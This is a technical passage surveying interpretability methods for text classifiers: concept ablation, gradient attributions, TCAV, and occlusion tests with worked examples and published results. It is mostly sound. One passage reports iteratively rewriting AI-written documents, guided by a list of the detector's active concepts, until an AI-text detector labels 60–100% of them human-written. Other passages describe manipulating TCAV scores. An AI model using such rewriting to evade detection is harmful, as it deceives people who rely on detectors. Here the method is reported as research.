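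Li and colleagues studied next-token prediction and did not include the flip rate. The flip rate is imprecise for rare concepts because it uses only one yes-or-no result per text. If a concept is active on 40 test texts and removing it changes the predicted class of five, the flip rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 26%. That interval is too wide to distinguish most of the methods in Le Bail and colleagues' comparison, let alone two concepts from the same SAE. The total variation distance uses the size of every change, so it usually gives a steadier ranking from the same 40 texts.

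## Estimating a concept's effect with gradients

Ablation needs a separate run of the upper block for every concept on every text. This is manageable with ClassifSAE's 20 concepts, but an SAE with hundreds of active units in one text would need hundreds of runs. Gradients can estimate the effects of all the concepts with a single backward pass through the upper block. The gradient for each concept measures how fast the class score changes when its activation changes slightly.

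### Activation times gradient

Write the class score as a function of the concept activations, $s(a_1, \dots, a_m)$. Ablating concept $j$ moves $a_j$ to zero and leaves the others alone. Over a short distance, a function changes by its slope times the distance moved, so the fall in the score is approximately

$$s(a) - s(a \text{ with } a_j = 0) \;\approx\; a_j \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j} .$$

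The first factor is how strongly the concept is present in the text, and the second is how much the score changes per unit of the concept. For an SAE, the second factor is $g \cdot d_j$, the dot product of the score's gradient with respect to the hidden state and the concept's direction.

In the two-concept classifier from the previous section, multiplying activation by gradient gives $5.0 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ for concept A and $0.8 \times 2.0 = 1.6$ for concept B. These products match the ablation results exactly because the classifier is a weighted sum. Ranking by activation put A first because it leaves out the gradient. Ranking by gradient alone could put a concept first even if its activation was zero and it contributed nothing to the prediction for this text.

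The product also has a sign, which the flip rate lacks. A positive value means the concept raised the score. Some researchers discard the sign. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sums absolute values over all tokens, which is enough to find influential concepts but doesn't show whether they raise or lower the score.

A global estimate should be calculated by multiplying the concept's activation by the score's slope on each text, then averaging the products. Suppose a concept has an activation of 4 on 2% of texts and zero elsewhere, and the score's slope with respect to that activation is 1 on those texts and 0 on the rest. The average of the products is 0.08. Multiplying the average activation by the average slope instead gives $0.08 \times 0.02 = 0.0016$, which is 50 times too small.

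### Where the straight line goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as the concept's activation falls to zero, but probabilities are far from linear. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a text a logit of 6, or a probability of 0.998, and one concept contributes 8 to that logit. Removing the concept lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.12, an actual drop of 0.88 that changes the predicted class.

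The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.0025 at this point. Activation times gradient therefore predicts a fall of $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$, less than a fortieth of the actual fall. Anyone who relied on this estimate would dismiss the concept that decided the class. The estimate can also be too large. If the logit were 0 and the concept still contributed 8, the method would predict a fall of 2.0, which is impossible for a probability, while the actual fall would be 0.50.

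The simplest remedy is to take the gradient of the logit instead of the probability. In the first example, this gives the correct answer of 8, and it also correctly predicts the flip because 8 is larger than the logit of 6. With more than two classes, the useful quantity is the predicted class's logit minus the next highest logit. The log probability doesn't solve the problem because it also flattens out when the probability is close to one.

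Even with logits, there may be several nonlinear layers between the hidden state and the output, so the logit can respond differently to a small change in a concept than to its complete removal.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, used earlier to trace a concept activation back to the tokens, can handle those bends. Here the path runs from baseline concept activations to the real ones. A concept's score is the change in its activation times the average slope of the class score with respect to that activation along the path. The jumps of a TopK SAE don't affect this calculation, because the encoder chooses its active units before the path begins.

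In the example with the logit of 6, the path runs from −2 to 6. The slope of the probability at four evenly spaced points (−1, 1, 3 and 5) averages 0.111. Multiplying this by the path's length, 8, gives 0.89, close to the true 0.88.

If only one concept changes along the path, though, the exact result is the ablation effect. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) derives this for concept vectors. When the baseline is the hidden state with some of the concept subtracted, the integrated score equals the difference between the model's outputs for the original state and the baseline. Ablation needs fewer steps, so one might as well run it instead.

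Moving all the concepts together saves work because a single path gives a score for each one. The scores should add up to the total change in the output, which provides a check on the calculation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* accepts a run only if the sum is within 1% of the total change and doubling the number of steps again leaves at least 48 of the top 50 concepts in place.

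Integrating gradients along a path that changes all concepts together measures something slightly different from removing a single concept. In the earlier example, two concepts that back each other up each add 2 to a logit with a bias of −1. Removing either one lowers the probability by 0.22, and removing both lowers it by 0.68. Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline gives each concept half of the combined drop, 0.34. This is a fairer account of such a pair, but 0.34 should not be reported as the effect of removing one of them.

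### How well the estimate predicts real ablations

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared gradient estimates with real ablations in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, on tasks such as naming capitals and completing simple sums. When ablating a single concept had any effect, the gradient had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model.

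They compared this with a prediction from correlation, made by a linear regression of the output on the concept's activation. The regression predicted the right sign in only 17–35% of cases. This is below the 50% expected from a coin toss partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the regression used only the last token, where many of the concepts were never active. Still, the gap is large, and the reason for it is general. In one of their toy cases, two numbers in the hidden state are always equal, but only the second affects the output. A regression on the first gives a slope of 1, while the gradient of the output with respect to it is 0. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two numbers would still always be equal.

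In one example from Guo and colleagues, the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected and ranked 39 concepts for the task. Ablating the top-ranked concept barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the hidden state only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, so it is an illustration, not extra evidence.

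They also amplified concepts to test how large a change the approximation can handle. When they added an amount equal to a concept's highest observed activation, the estimate nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. An ablation removes only the activation already present, so it normally falls within the range where the estimate works.

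Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Input Activations* how much activation alone leaves out. They took questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly and ranked the SAE concepts at layer 9 in two ways, by average activation over the tokens and by activation times gradient, which they call GradSAE. For each ranking, they removed the top concepts and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

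| Concepts removed | Exact match, ranked by activation | Exact match, ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half of the active ones (about 51) | 53.4% | 30.6% |

When the ten most active concepts were removed, the model still got nearly 92% of the answers right, but removing the ten chosen with gradients made it get almost half wrong. Activation still gave some indication of a concept's effect, since removing the ten least active concepts left 98.5% of the answers intact. On average, only 18% of the concepts in the top half by activation were also in the top half by GradSAE.

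When several questions concerned the same passage, about 90% of the most active concepts stayed the same from one question to the next, compared with 50% of the concepts chosen with gradients. The most active concepts changed less because activation mostly describes the text the model has read, which hardly changes between questions, whereas which concepts matter also depends on the answer.

The gap was wider in later layers. With half of the active concepts removed at layer 20, exact match was 73.8% for activation and 9.1% for GradSAE. The gap was narrower for a Llama 3 model, where exact match with ten concepts removed was 80.0% for activation and 58.1% for GradSAE.

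These results all come from question answering, not classification. The answers are a few words long and come from a huge vocabulary, so there are many ways to make them wrong. The same damage may not change the prediction of a classifier with four classes, and concepts trained on the classification task, like ClassifSAE's, may be more uniformly relevant than those of a general SAE. The size of the gap is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on AG News. The finding that the two rankings can disagree badly should still carry over, and checking this takes one backward pass.

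### The TCAV score

For concepts that a user defines with examples, the standard gradient test is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from Kim and colleagues. It takes the concept vector $v$, scaled to length one, and computes the directional derivative of the class logit,

$$S(x) = \nabla s\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v ,$$

which is the rate at which the logit rises as the hidden state moves towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's texts for which this is positive:

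$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X|} .$$

If nudging the hidden state towards an "agency copy" concept raises the World logit for 90 of 100 world news items, the score is 0.9.

Unlike activation times gradient, the score uses the gradient but not the activation. It describes how the classifier's output would change if a text had slightly more of the concept, even if the text has none of it. A score of 0.9 for agency copy would therefore not show that agency copy contributed to the classification of the basketball report.

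The score also ignores the size of the effect, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A concept that raises the logit by 0.001 per unit on every text scores 1.0, while one that raises it by 5 on 60% of texts and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest scores 0.6.

Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether a concept's influence is consistent across its retrained vectors, testing whether the TCAV scores differ from 0.5. According to Schrouff and colleagues, the published code instead compares them with the scores of random concepts. This is safer because the scores of random vectors do not always average 0.5. They averaged 0.7 for two of the three classifiers in an experiment on abusive language described below.

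A concept can pass the test even if the model doesn't use it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal from vertical bars in images. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the answer, and the network classified every test image correctly. Colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but their signs were consistent enough to pass. The integrated score that Schrouff and colleagues developed, which accounts for the size of the derivatives and how much of the concept is present, did not produce this false positive.

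Scores near 0.5 can also be unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that different random examples give different vectors, and therefore different scores for the same concept in the same model. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain that more examples make the vector more stable, but not necessarily the score. When the true derivative is close to zero, even a tiny error in the vector can turn a "yes" into a "no". They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, on which a derivative near zero counts as about one half, a clearly positive one as 1, and a clearly negative one as 0. They also advise using all the examples to compute one good vector instead of splitting them among many poorer ones and averaging the scores.

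### An early test on abusive-language classifiers

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, tested whether TCAV can detect a classifier that relies too heavily on one concept. The concept was the use of negative emotion words to describe a protected group, such as immigrants or disabled people. Such descriptions are often abusive, but people who object to them will use the same words. A classifier that treats these words as sufficient for a text to be abusive will flag the objections too.

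They compared three public classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa and named after their training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval. As a reference, they used 280 sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors. Half were hateful, for instance calling a group disgusting, and half denounced hate, for instance telling someone to stop calling a group disgusting.

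For every threshold between 0 and 1, they counted a sentence as flagged if its probability of abuse was above the threshold, and computed the accuracy. The false-sufficiency score is one minus the area under the resulting curve. Because the two halves are equal in size, the score has a simple equivalent:

$$\text{false sufficiency} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\big(\bar p_{\text{hateful}} - \bar p_{\text{not hateful}}\big) ,$$

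where $\bar p$ is the average probability of abuse. A perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0, and one that gives both kinds of sentence the same average probability scores 0.5. TweetEval scored 0.50, so on average it did not distinguish hate from objections to hate at all. Civil Comments (0.41) and Jigsaw (0.40) were only a little better, with differences of about 0.18 and 0.20 in average probability.

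The team obtained the concept vectors by putting 368 words for disgust and anger into short sentences about the protected groups and contrasting those sentences with random tweets. They then computed two scores on 2,000 other tweets. "Direction" is the ordinary TCAV score. "Magnitude" is the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the number of tweets, so unlike "Direction" it takes the size of the derivatives into account.

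| Classifier | False sufficiency | Direction (random concepts) | Magnitude (random concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5), not significant | 0.05 (0.00), significant |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.0 (0.7), significant | 0.04 (0.05), not significant |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.0 (0.7), significant | 0.15 (0.01), significant |

Direction and magnitude agree only for TweetEval. For Civil Comments, only the magnitude differs significantly from that of random concepts, and for Jigsaw, only the direction does. The ordinary TCAV score is 1.0 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, so it does not show that TweetEval is the worst of the three, while the magnitude shows this clearly.

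Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the TCAV scores give insights similar to those from the test sentences, without anyone having to write the sentences. That holds for TweetEval, but their second experiment is evidence against it for the other two classifiers. That experiment used groups without protected status, such as doctors and football players, and treated disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately. For all four emotions, Civil Comments had a higher false-sufficiency score than Jigsaw, but Jigsaw had the higher TCAV direction and magnitude. For anger, Civil Comments had a false-sufficiency score of 0.35 and a magnitude of 0.02, while Jigsaw had 0.28 and 0.05.

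This can happen because a classifier can respond strongly to angry words and also to the rest of the sentence, which lets it separate the two kinds of sentence well. TCAV measures only the response to the angry words. The magnitudes of the derivatives are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on the scale of the hidden states. Doubling every number in the hidden state and halving the weights applied to it would leave the classifier's behavior unchanged but halve the derivatives.

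The team warns that the scores are only for comparing classifiers and that a classifier with good scores may still be flawed. The study's results, from three classifiers with one clear outlier, support using the magnitude as a quick warning sign, but test sentences in which the concept appears in both classes are still better evidence.

### Choosing the vector to get the answer

A more basic objection is that the concept vector depends on the texts *without* the concept, which the user chooses more or less freely. When the vector is the difference between two averages, for example, any shift in the average of the non-concept texts shifts the vector by the same amount. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, used this dependence to manipulate the TCAV scores of an image classifier. They searched for changes that would give the derivatives a chosen sign for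 each class, and could push the scores towards 0 or 1 without changing the classifier. They worked directly on the hidden states and present the attack as a worst case, so it does not show how easily someone could do the same by selecting real texts.

The concept examples are another weak point. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Brittle Interpretations*, made small changes to pictures of stripes to weaken the measured link between stripes and zebras in an image classifier. In two of the four layers they attacked, these targeted changes had almost no effect. In another layer, the average derivative fell from 0.80 to 0.40, but random noise alone lowered it by 0.27, which suggests that the measure is fragile even without an attacker.

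A user can also go wrong in this way by accident. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, audited a skin-cancer classifier for a timestamp that had never appeared in its training images. They varied how often the timestamp appeared in the audit images alongside another artefact that the classifier did rely on. The importance that one method based on concept vectors gave to the timestamp ranged from 0.5% to 11% across sets of audit images. The classifier might respond a little to an unfamiliar timestamp, but it did not change between audits, so the variation must come from the images.

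For text, the equivalent precaution is to repeat the test with several kinds of non-concept texts, not just several random samples of one kind.

### What activates a concept and what the concept does

Gradients and ablations can also show that a concept's name, taken from the texts that activate it, describes its effect poorly. Arad and colleagues found that the same concept rarely had both a high input score and a high output score, and that the scores varied by layer. In the first half of the layers in the Gemma 2 models, concepts mostly matched the tokens that activated them and had little direct effect on the next word. In the last third, they mostly matched the words they promoted. Concepts in the layers between scored low on both.

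The output score also helps with steering, which means amplifying a concept to push the generated text towards a topic. Keeping only concepts with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of on-topic words per text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. On a public benchmark, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for SAEs, but part of that comes from their replication, which scored higher than the original even without selection. Compared with their own unselected concepts, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several tasks, that choosing the concepts whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

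Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) showed how this affects naming a concept in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One of their concepts activates on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. A name based on only the inputs or only the effect would be inadequate, but the two together suggest trade wars and bidding wars.

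They had a language model describe thousands of concepts, either from the texts that activate them or from the words they promote. To test a description, they amplified the concept and asked another language model which of three sets of texts resulted, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 concepts, that model chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts and 57% with descriptions based on promoted words. Descriptions based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a concept, and combining the two kinds usually worked best on both tests.

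The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 concepts whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the concepts and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the promoted words were either more general than the activating texts or related to a different aspect of the same idea, as in the war example.

A classifier has only a few classes, so a concept's effect on the output is much easier to describe. The concept's average effect on each class logit, measured by ablation or estimated with gradients, can be reported next to the texts that activate it. An entry for the World concept might read "activates on agency tags; raises World by 0.4 and lowers Sports by 0.3" (the numbers are invented). If the concept lowered the Sports logit but left the World logit unchanged, it could still cause the basketball error, but the name "World"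 would be misleading.

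## Occluding the highlighted tokens to see whether the class changes

Ablations and gradients start at the hidden state, so they can show that the World concept raised the basketball report's World score, but not that the AFP tag contributed. The direct way to test whether the highlighted words mattered is to remove them from the text and rerun the whole classifier.

### The procedure

The simplest version is leave-one-out occlusion, for which Sun cites a 2016 paper by Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky. It removes one token at a time and records the fall in the class score:

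$$o_t = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus t}),$$

where $s$ is the class score and $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text without token $t$. These values are themselves an attribution. To test highlights that came from a concept, one removes the highlighted tokens together:

1. Run the classifier on the full text, note the predicted class, and use the score of that class throughout.
2. Rank the tokens by concept activation. If the text has only one activation, rank them by their contribution to it.
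3. Occlude the top $k$ tokens, with $k$ chosen in advance, and run the classifier again.
4. Repeat with other sets of $k$ tokens from the same text: random tokens, tokens matched for frequency and position, and the top tokens of an ordinary attribution method.

The first step prevents a simple mistake. Suppose the classifier gives World a probability of 0.90 before occlusion, then gives Sports 0.93 and World 0.05 afterward. Someone who compared only the highest probabilities would see a change of 0.03 and conclude that the tokens hardly mattered, even though the probability of World fell by 0.85. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) therefore holds the class fixed in its definitions.

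The second step should rank tokens by their signed attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the common practice of removing the tokens with the largest attributions in either direction. This removes tokens that support the class together with tokens that oppose it, so their effects can cancel.

Each control in the last step rules out a different explanation of a large fall. Random tokens show how much the score falls when the text loses any $k$ tokens. They are fairly easy to beat because many of them will be words like "the" and "of". Matched tokens are a harder test. For the AFP tag, a good match would be another uncommon word from the same part of the report, in case the classifier is sensitive to rare words or to how a text begins. The attribution method targets the class score directly, so occluding its top tokens should usually lower the score more than occluding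 those of a single concept. The concept's tokens don't need to have as large an effect, since other concepts also contribute to the score. But if occluding them lowers the score no more than occluding the random and matched tokens, the highlighting gives the reader no information about the class.

The sets of tokens being compared must all be the same size, because size can affect the score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines an existing measure that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. On IMDB film reviews with a Llama model, random scores got 0.132 on the version that rewards keeping the right words, and integrated gradients got 0.089. But the random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept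 only 18. When Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, random scores came last.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two usual measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let $R$ be the set of highlighted tokens, $x_{\setminus R}$ the text without them, and $x_R$ a text with only them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency score} = s(x) - s(x_R).$$

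Here $s$ is the probability of the predicted class. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that removing the highlighted tokens lowers this probability a lot, and a low sufficiency score, meaning that the highlighted tokens alone keep it nearly as high.

Take an invented example with two highlighted tokens:

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of the predicted class |
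|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Without the two highlighted tokens | 0.55 |
| Only the two highlighted tokens | 0.80 |
| Without two random tokens | 0.52 |

Comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.55 = 0.35$ and the sufficiency score is $0.90 - 0.80 = 0.10$. Removing two random tokens lowers the probability by 0.38, so on this evidence the highlights do no better than chance, although both scores look good without this random baseline. The classifier may be fragile on this text.

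One random pair is not enough for a comparison, since it may include an important word. A text of 40 tokens has only 780 pairs, so one can try them all. If 300 of them lower the probability by 0.35 or more, the highlighted pair's effect is not unusual. If only eight do, the highlighted pair is in roughly the top 1%. For larger sets or longer texts, a few hundred random draws are enough. The sufficiency score also needs a control, in which the classifier is given only two random tokens. If that text gets a probability of 0.78, the classifier probably assigns this class to almost any short text, and the 0.80 is not evidence that the highlighted tokens matter.

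*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) counts an attribution as faithful if masking its top tokens lowers the model's performance more than masking random tokens does. Many evaluations still report only the drop from masking the top tokens.

The choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers often average over several values. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes both measures for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. Deletion and insertion curves show the whole range. A deletion curve plots the class score as one removes tokens, starting with the highest ranked. An insertion curve starts from a text with every token occluded and plots the score as one restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

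The curves and the two measures are closely related. If $D(q)$ is the height of the deletion curve after removing the top share $q$ of the tokens, and $I(q)$ is the height of the insertion curve after restoring the same share, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness at } q = s(x) - D(q), \qquad \text{sufficiency score at } q = s(x) - I(q),$$

provided that the occlusion works the same way in both. Average comprehensiveness is therefore the original score minus the average height of the deletion curve. The curves' advantage is that they show where in the ranking the effect lies. If the score stays flat until 40% of the text is gone, the two or three words in the display did not decide the class.

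Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank explanations differently. Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full text. It is 0.40 without token A and 0.50 with A alone, compared with 0.80 without token B and 0.85 with B alone. A scores better on comprehensiveness (0.50 against 0.10), but B scores better on sufficiency (0.05 against 0.40, where lower is better). Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are possible between these two measures, and between each of them and a third, infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score. They conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by what the explanation is meant to show. Comprehensiveness is the relevant measure for the claim that the AFP tag drove the prediction, while sufficiency tests whether the tag alone would have been enough.

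### Measuring the concept and the class together

A concept-based explanation also includes a claim about the concept, which the same occlusion can test. One removes the highlighted tokens, records how much the concept activation and the class score fall, and compares each fall with that for the control tokens. The table shows the four possible results, where "falls" means that the value falls clearly more than it does for the control tokens.

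| Concept activation | Class score | What one can say |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The tokens activate the concept and support the class. |
| Falls | Does not fall | The tokens activate the concept, but the class does not depend on them in this text. |
| Does not fall | Falls | The tokens support the class, but the concept is the wrong name for what they do. |
| Does not fall | Does not fall | The test supports neither claim. |

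In the AFP example, the second result would mean that deleting the tag removes most of the World concept's activation, but the classifier still predicts World, perhaps because of "Lithuania" and "United States". This would show that the tag activates the concept, which helps in naming the concept, but not that the tag caused the error. Checking the logit before drawing this conclusion would help, because a probability close to one can hide a real effect of deleting the tag. Other words may also have taken over the tag's role, a problem the next section discusses.

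The third result can occur when the highlights came from an unreliable approximation, or when the concept appears at so many positions that occluding a few makes little difference. The highlighted words are then worth showing, but without the concept's name.

When a concept has a separate activation at each token, deleting "AFP" also deletes the activation at "AFP", so the concept would appear to fall whatever the classifier does. The measurement should instead come from the remaining text, for instance the highest activation among the other tokens, or from the hidden state the classifier uses for its decision.

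Even the first result leaves the route open, because the tokens could lower the concept and the class score separately. One can test the route by occluding the tokens and then putting the lost concept activation back:

$$h' = h(x_{\setminus R}) + \big(a_j(x) - a_j(x_{\setminus R})\big)\, d_j .$$

The rest of the classifier then runs on $h'$, with everything else taken from the occluded text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the World logit is 3.0 for the full report and 1.5 without the tag. If restoring the concept brings the logit back to 2.8, the concept accounts for most of the fall. If the logit only reaches 1.6, nearly all of the tag's effect bypassed the concept. This test takes one more run of the upper block. It checks whether these words led to this class through this concept, which is the claim readers are most likely to take from the display.

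### The closest published tests

No published study appears to have run this full test on a text classifier, though a few come close. The test involves ranking tokens by the activation of a named concept, occluding the top ones, and comparing the fall in the class score with the fall for matched controls.

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, rank tokens by directions in the hidden states of three language models, with three to seven billion parameters, that they had fine-tuned as classifiers. For each text, they find directions that describe how the hidden state changes as the model reads from one token to the next. They keep the five most prominent, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_5$, and score each token by how far it moves the hidden state along them:

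$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{|\langle h_t - h_{t-1},\, \phi_i\rangle|}{\lVert \phi_i \rVert} .$$

This is similar to ranking tokens by concept activation, except that the directions have no names and the absolute value discards the sign. The team replaced the top tokens with whitespace and measured how far accuracy fell. They did the same for integrated gradients and for directions from principal component analysis (PCA). They also had GPT-4.1 list the words that it considered most important for each label, and measured what share of those words each method found. These are the results for hateful posts:

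| Method | Llama: words found | Llama: accuracy drop | Qwen: words found | Qwen: accuracy drop | Mistral: words found | Mistral: accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 60% | 50.7% | 60% | 57.0% | 62% | 34.8% |
| PCA | 60% | 56.9% | 60% | 47.8% | 67% | 51.2% |
| DMDINTEL | 64% | 45.5% | 64% | 44.3% | 65% | 44.5% |

On Llama and Qwen, the method that agreed most with GPT-4.1 about which words were important caused the smallest fall in accuracy when its words were masked. Agreement with GPT-4.1 measures plausibility and the fall in accuracy measures faithfulness, so by these measures the most plausible method was the least faithful. Joshi and colleagues write that their method consistently came first or second in the masking test. In their own accuracy figures, which also cover positive and negative reviews, it came last of the three in four of nine comparisons.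 They report no figures for masking random tokens, so we can't tell how much of each drop comes from losing text in general.

*Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) studied a classifier that assigns diagnosis and treatment codes to clinical notes. Tokens are highlighted using attention weights, not concept activations, and an SAE then breaks each highlighted token down into concepts. Removing the highlighted tokens entirely lowered the probability of the top code by 0.834 on average, while removing only their SAE concepts lowered it by 0.837. The similar drops suggest that the concepts contain most of the information the classifier uses from those tokens.

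The same experiment shows that a large fall proves little by itself. When Wu and colleagues replaced the SAE's directions with random ones, the top code's probability fell by 0.845, slightly more than with the real concepts. But the total change in probability across the other codes was 388 with random directions, compared with 2.6 with the SAE's, because the random directions had badly damaged the hidden state. A news classifier with four classes has far fewer other outputs in which to notice such damage, so it is even more important to occlude random tokens as a control. Wu and colleagues did not report a random-token control.

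Research on images has come closer to the full design. *MACE* (2020) extracts concepts from an image classifier, masks the regions where they are active, and measures how much the class probability falls. It compares this fall with the falls caused by masks from saliency maps (the image version of token attributions) and from randomly combined activation maps. The concept masks caused the largest fall at every threshold. But *MACE* masked the regions of all the concepts together, because masking one concept often left the prediction unchanged. Masking the tokens highlighted for one concept may also fail to change a text classifier's prediction.

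Dugan and colleagues tested the effect on both the concept and the class, though they rewrote the text instead of occluding it. They used 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each of two datasets, one with a wide range of texts and one with peer reviews. For each concept that contributed to a prediction, they gave Gemini the concept's written description and had it rewrite the document to remove only that concept. They then measured the changes in that concept's activation, the other concepts' activations, and the classifier's logit.

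The weights of these classifiers show exactly how each concept affects the logit, so any unexpected change in the logit must come from the text. When the classifier included only well-described concepts, the logit moved in the predicted direction for 89% to 99% of concepts on the peer reviews, depending on the version, but for only 60% to 81% on the varied texts. The other concepts also moved, by 0.12 to 0.27 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.37 to 0.63 for the target. Even someone who knows exactly how a concept affects the logit can therefore wrongly predict whether removing it from the text will raise or lower the logit, because words that express one concept usually express others too.

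Dugan and colleagues also tried rewriting 2,500 AI-written documents per dataset to make the classifiers label them human-written. One round of rewriting with a plain request to sound more human flipped at most 8.7% of predictions. Three rounds, each with a fresh list of the active concepts, flipped 60% to 100%. The list clearly helps, though the extra rounds probably account for some of the difference.

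One can also add tokens instead of occluding them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserts the three tokens that most activate an SAE concept into unrelated text, and measures only whether the concept becomes active. Adding the AFP tag to sports reports in the same way and also recording the World score would test whether the tag is sufficient in Balkır and colleagues' sense.

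### A dementia classifier whose highlights failed

*Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) reports one of the more thorough occlusion tests of a text classifier. The study ranked tokens by integrated gradients towards the class, not by concept activation, so it doesn't test concept highlights directly. It is relevant because it compares the information in a hidden state with the effect of the highlighted words, and the two gave opposite impressions of the same model.

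The task is to tell from a transcript of speech whether the speaker has dementia. The 48 test transcripts, half from people with dementia and half from healthy people, are descriptions of a picture called the Cookie Theft. The team trained three classifiers on the same data, all from the same BERT model, and repeated each training with five random seeds:

- The prompt-based model puts the transcript into a template that ends by stating the patient's diagnosis, with a placeholder where the diagnosis should be. The model fills in a word, and words like "healthy" or "alzheimer's" determine the class.
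- The plain classifier sees only the transcript and computes the class from the special token at the start.
- The control uses the template but computes the class in the same way as the plain classifier.

The prompt-based model was the most accurate, at 82.9% compared with 80.8% for each of the others. To see how much information about the diagnosis its hidden states contained, the team trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier recovered the diagnosis from the final hidden state at the placeholder with an F1 score of 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 for the states that the other two models used for their predictions. With shuffled labels, the score for the placeholder fell to 0.47, so its hidden state did contain information about the diagnosis.

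For the occlusion test, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ranked the tokens in each transcript by how strongly they supported dementia. They then masked the top tokens and measured how much the probability of dementia fell (deletion), and restored those tokens to a masked input and measured how much it rose (insertion). Both numbers should be positive if the highlighted tokens support the prediction.

| Model | Deletion: 5% | Deletion: 20% | Deletion: 50% | Insertion: 5% | Insertion: 20% | Insertion: 50% |
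|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Plain | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Plain with template | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

The model with the most informative hidden state failed the insertion test. Restoring the half of the tokens scored as the strongest evidence for dementia lowered its probability of dementia by 0.092, while the same step raised the plain classifier's by 0.122. The template can't fully explain this, because the third model also used it and behaved like the plain classifier. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the prediction at the placeholder depends on combinations of the transcript, the prompt and the diagnosis words, which scores for single tokens can't represent well.

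The insertion results are clear enough to take seriously, but their meaning is limited. The deletion effects are tiny for all three models, and the plain classifier's are smaller than the variation between its five seeds, so deletion alone hardly shows that any of the highlights worked. The definition of insertion is also unclear. As defined, the test starts with the selected tokens masked and then restores them, which would recover the original transcript and give the same number as deletion. The numbers differ, so the test must have started from some other input, perhaps a transcript with everything masked.

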